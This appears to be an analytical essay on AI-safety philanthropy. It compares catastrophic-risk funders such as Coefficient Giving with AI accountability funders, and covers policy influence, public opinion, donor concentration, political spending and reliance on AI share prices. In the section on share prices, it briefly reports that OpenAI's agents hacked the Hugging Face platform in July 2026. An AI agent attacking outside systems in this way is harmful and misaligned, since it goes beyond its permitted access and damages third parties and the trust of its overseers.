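The FTX Future Fund shows the risk of counting expected money as grants. In February 2022, it planned to give up to $1 billion that year. It had awarded $160 million by September, and only about $32 million of its grants through August were for AI safety. Some recipients later had to give money back. Anthropic is a very different company from FTX, but its founders' and employees' shares are not yet grants either. Adding $6.84 billion a year for these shares to the 2026 estimates would raise the central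 ratio from about 18 to 1 to more than 100 to 1 before any of that money had reached a nonprofit.

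## What a difference in money says about influence

Critics of catastrophic-risk philanthropy argue that its larger budget lets a few donors decide which AI dangers governments take seriously. The money clearly built a larger field and gave it access to officials. The evidence that the money set the policy agenda is much weaker, partly because AI companies were issuing the same warnings at the same time.

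### The argument that money sets the agenda

The argument has four steps:

1. A few rich donors pay for most of the work on catastrophic AI risk.
2. Their money supports organizations and jobs that would not otherwise exist.
3. Those organizations get journalists, officials and the public to focus on catastrophe.
4. Governments then adopt the rules the donors want, or neglect the harms AI already causes.

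Two open letters brought the idea of human extinction from AI into the news in 2023. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *2023* traces each to an organization with one dominant donor. The Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, had received nearly 90% of its funds from Elon Musk. The Center for AI Safety, whose letter compared the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, had received over 90% of its funds from Open Philanthropy.

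A year later, Techdirt's *2024* gave two examples of the effect on legislation. The first was the EU's AI Act. Weiss-Blatt attributes its coverage of general-purpose AI partly to lobbying by Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The second was SB 1047, a California bill with strict liability for AI developers. Groups with effective altruist funding supported the bill.

In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, extended the argument to public opinion by blaming Americans' distrust of AI on "propaganda money" from effective altruist billionaires (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

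AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, also objects, but it wants more regulation of existing systems, whereas Sacks wants little regulation. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that some donors multiply a small chance of extinction by a vast number of future people, and so will always put catastrophe ahead of any present harm. They add that such views "receive outsized resources", citing $336 million from Open Philanthropy for alignment research. That sum is close to Campos and Schiff's total for all of Open Philanthropy's AI risk grants, so it probably includes much policy work too.

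In April 2026, AlgorithmWatch published *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), which argues that AI executives talked about future catastrophes to distract lawmakers from discrimination and deepfakes. US government and European Commission documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning from the second open letter and then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up.

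Weiss-Blatt and Kayser-Bril describe the same letter. Weiss-Blatt emphasizes the nonprofit that organized it and that nonprofit's donor, while Kayser-Bril emphasizes the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it. If von der Leyen listened because of who signed, the grant bought only part of the letter's influence, perhaps a small part.

### How the funders respond

Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that much of its work supports scientific and technological progress, and that leaders across the political spectrum share its concern about AI's risks. That addresses the charge of extremism, but not whether its grants changed public opinion. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, addressed that question more directly, telling Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about.

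Catastrophic-risk funders also say they have too little money. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropy for reducing climate risk at about $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, roughly 20 times its estimate for AI safety and security in 2024. This implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, but in the available records, Coefficient's technical safety, security and field-building commitments, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations and Longview's grants add up to only about $240 million for 2024. Using that figure, climate philanthropy was roughly 40 to 60 times as large, although including policy grants and smaller donors would narrow the gap.

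The comparison with climate giving also went out of date quickly. If climate giving is still at its 2023 level, it is now only about 5 to 15 times the estimates for catastrophic-risk philanthropy in 2026. It is 150 to 250 times the central estimate for AI accountability in 2025, so a funder persuaded by the climate comparison should consider accountability work even more neglected. Neither ratio shows how much money a field needs, which depends on how serious the problem is and what more money could achieve.

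The accountability funders usually compare their spending with the AI industry's. In Fast Company's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*, MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, says even the foundation's entire $9 billion in assets would not come close to what technology companies and their investors are spending. Humanity AI's five-year pledge equals a quarter of one early funding round at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI startup. Michele Jawando, Omidyar Network's president, says the aim is to bring more people into the conversation.

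Both groups of funders spend far less than AI companies, but the companies spend most of their money on building and selling AI. Industry's spending on lobbying, elections and public relations would be a better comparison for judging influence over policy.

### Public opinion

Donors do not seem to have bought public opinion on catastrophic AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that catastrophe was at the bottom of the public's list of worries. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk below job losses and effects on human relationships. Donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the previous decade, but mostly on persuading elite institutions.

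Sacks's polling figures are also weak evidence of the donors' influence. China and the United States differ in their media, politics and recent economic growth, any of which could affect attitudes to AI. A better test would compare the United States with similar countries where these donors spend little, or track American opinion before and after the spending rose.

Money can buy an audience. ControlAI is a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligent AI. All the videos on its own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million. Whether those viewers changed their minds is unknown. Events can reach far more people than a campaign. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why a warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic,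 went viral in September when so many earlier warnings had not. Annual grant totals can't explain such a sudden change in attention.

### Officials and laws

The case for influence over officials is stronger. Loi and colleagues give the example of Max Katz, who joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022 through a technology policy fellowship from Open Philanthropy. Heinrich was one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024, though Loi and colleagues do not identify a position that he took because of Katz.

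Some of the best evidence comes from funders. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantmaking, wrote that most concrete progress came from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". Possible examples included government AI safety institutes, the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, and export controls on chips. Muehlhauser did not say how many of these people had Open Philanthropy grants, and funders have an obvious reason to think their field mattered.

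Coefficient Giving can show a more direct link between money and influence for its technical grants. It funded Cybench, which tests AI models' hacking abilities, and LAB-Bench, which tests them on biology. Evaluators now use both to check advanced models before release. Grants like these influence how governments measure danger, even if they don't affect which laws pass.

The movement's record on legislation is mixed. Despite its large budget, it lost one of its most prominent legislative fights when California's governor vetoed SB 1047. Techdirt describes 2024 as the year of a backlash against the movement.

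Kayser-Bril's timeline raises another difficulty for the argument. Catastrophic-risk funders probably already gave more than accountability funders in 2018 and 2021, yet the 2021 Commission document did not mention societal collapse. The policy debate changed in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but the ratio of the two groups' giving was about the same as before, so the size of the gap in any one year does not explain the timing. The earlier grants may still have mattered, because they paid for experts and organizations that were ready when interest rose.

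Accountability researchers have had influence despite small budgets. Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini's facial-recognition research changed companies' policies in 2020, before DAIR existed and before foundations gave most of the money described above. The AI Now Institute gives lawmakers technical advice that they might otherwise get only from industry, according to Fast Company. It is hard to credit a particular law to that advice or to most catastrophic-risk grants.

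Ideas also move from the poorer field to the richer one. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute promoted a joint declaration whose priorities included "Accountability for AI companies", and labor unions signed it. But Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money going to opposing AI camps has polarized policymakers at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

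### What the money buys

Part of the gap exists because technical research is expensive. Researchers need computing power, and their employers compete with AI companies for staff. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) covers one technical group's funding commitments from 2025 alone. Redwood Research's latest grant is worth about $35 million a year, enough for 70 grants the size of those Humanity AI gave AI Now and DAIR.

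Without Coefficient's $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building, the central estimate for catastrophic-risk philanthropy in 2025 falls to about $139 million, a little over twice the central estimate for accountability. This is a very rough guide to spending on policy and public debate, because the $139 million includes other funders' technical grants, while the field-building money subtracted includes training for people who go on to work in government. Still, a ratio near 2 to 1 is probably more relevant to a dispute about lobbying and advocacy than the overall ratio of 8 to 1.

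The table compares typical grant sizes. The figures for Coefficient and the other safety funders are from Manifund, and the figure for Europe is from Politjobs' *European AI & Society Fund*, an older description of that fund's work.

| Funder or program | Period | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | 2025 | 226 | About $400 million | $1.8 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | 89 | $35 million | $390,000 |
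| Manifund | 2025 | 234 | $6 million | $26,000 |
| MacArthur, for Humanity AI | Since October 2025 | 8 | $10 million | $1.25 million |
| Humanity AI pooled fund | May 2026 | 11 | $8 million | $730,000 |
| European AI & Society Fund | From 2020 | Over 40 organizations | Over €7.5 million | At most about €190,000 each |

MacArthur's average grant is not far below Coefficient's. Coefficient differs mainly in making many more grants of this kind and, since 2025, a few very large ones. Its $160 million grant to Resolution is 20 times the pooled fund's first round.

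A funder with more money cannot always find good ways to spend it. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent years looking for right-of-center groups working on catastrophic AI risk. It had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, but few proposals seemed good enough.

### How much depends on one donor

Coefficient supplied roughly 70% to 90% of catastrophic-risk grant dollars in 2025. No accountability funder is known to have had a comparable share that year. McGovern's relevant grants were about 13% to 23% of the estimated accountability total. Ford may have supplied over 40% around 2021, but that depends on a guess about how much of its technology budget went to AI. *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*, from the European AI & Society Fund, describes a pledge that averages less than €600,000 per funder.

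Staff numbers are similarly lopsided. According to Manifund's summer 2026 figures, Coefficient had 70 full-time staff for AI safety, out of just over 100 at all the funders listed. The OpenAI Foundation had two people for an expected $250 million. No comparable count exists for accountability funders, whose program officers often also cover other technology issues.

A dominant donor has considerable power over its own field, whether or not it has power over governments. Good Ventures, which provides most of the money for Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy), told Coefficient that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. Muehlhauser's team looked for other donors, but a commenter on his post argued that the refusal still discouraged people from starting groups to do this work. The commenter estimated that Good Ventures provided at least 95% of the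 giving that Coefficient influenced. Muehlhauser disputed this, especially for AI policy, and Coefficient's own figures for 2024 imply about 85% across all causes.

Dependence on one donor can also make a policy group less persuasive. Coefficient Giving calls money "less fungible in policy work" because officials care where it comes from. A group that lobbies in Europe, for example, benefits from having European donors. Many of Coefficient Giving's grantees want most of their money to come from other donors. A dollar from a new donor may therefore buy more influence than another dollar from the largest donor.

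Foundation money raises a question about democracy even when it is well spread. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich says big philanthropy exercises private power over public life. He thinks it earns legitimacy by testing ideas that voters or legislatures can later adopt. Alexander Berger of Coefficient, which helps fund Asterisk, replies that large gifts are an extension of ordinary personal giving, and that philanthropy can help people whom elections and markets neglect. Reich's criticism also applies to Ford and MacArthur, since they use private wealth to influence policy.

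### Money outside both totals

Three other sources of money affect the same debates:

- **Company safety teams.** AI companies do not usually publish what they spend on safety research. The estimate of $32 million for four companies dates from 2023, and current spending is probably much higher.
- **Government institutes.** The United States, Britain and several other countries have AI safety institutes, but no reliable combined budget is available for 2026. Berger told Smith that the institutes have had trouble keeping staff, so money may not be their only constraint.
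- **Political action committees.** Leading the Future, which opposes most AI regulation, had spent $28.4 million by mid-October 2026, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

That one committee's spending equals between 25% and 70% of what mainstream foundations will probably commit to AI accountability this year. Its results also show that spending can fail to produce influence. It started with more than $100 million from technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores in a New York congressional race. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

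Hashim and Irwin, writing before the November election, conclude that campaign money cannot overcome voters' desire for regulation. But committees that favor regulation were spending too. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047. A count limited to foundation grants would not include any of this campaign spending.

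### Dependence on AI share prices

Much of the new money that catastrophic-risk groups hope for would come from shares in the companies they study. Stan (2026), in *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, warns that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Stan's example is Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July 2026. Redwood depends heavily on Coefficient, which expects fortunes made in AI to supply much of the field's future funding.

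Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn may have a conflict of interest because they were early investors in Anthropic, and strict regulation could in principle cost them money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" to propose measures that would really hurt those companies.

Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Most of its money so far has come from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, though Facebook's parent, Meta, also develops AI. Muehlhauser has posted a list of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees who criticized leading AI companies. The list contained a few errors, but it is evidence that grantees can criticize these companies in public, though it can't show which criticisms or proposals people kept to themselves.

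The other danger is that the expected money never arrives. Berger acknowledges in Asterisk that forecasts of new giving depend on the value of "two specific and potentially volatile companies", and advises donors who have cash now to spend it faster. Reich is more worried that donors will hold on to their money, because rich people have tended to give away only 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year. If the new donors gave 1.5% of their assets a year instead of 10%, the forecast of $37 billion would fall to about $5.6 billion even if share prices didn't fall.

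Mainstream foundations would lose money in a market crash too, but a diversified endowment is safer than a large stake in one AI company. Some funders want to avoid the industry's money altogether. In *Reclaiming AI for people, society and planet*, the European AI & Society Fund promises to seek funding "free from the grip of corporate ties", and Astralis has a similar policy on the catastrophic-risk side.
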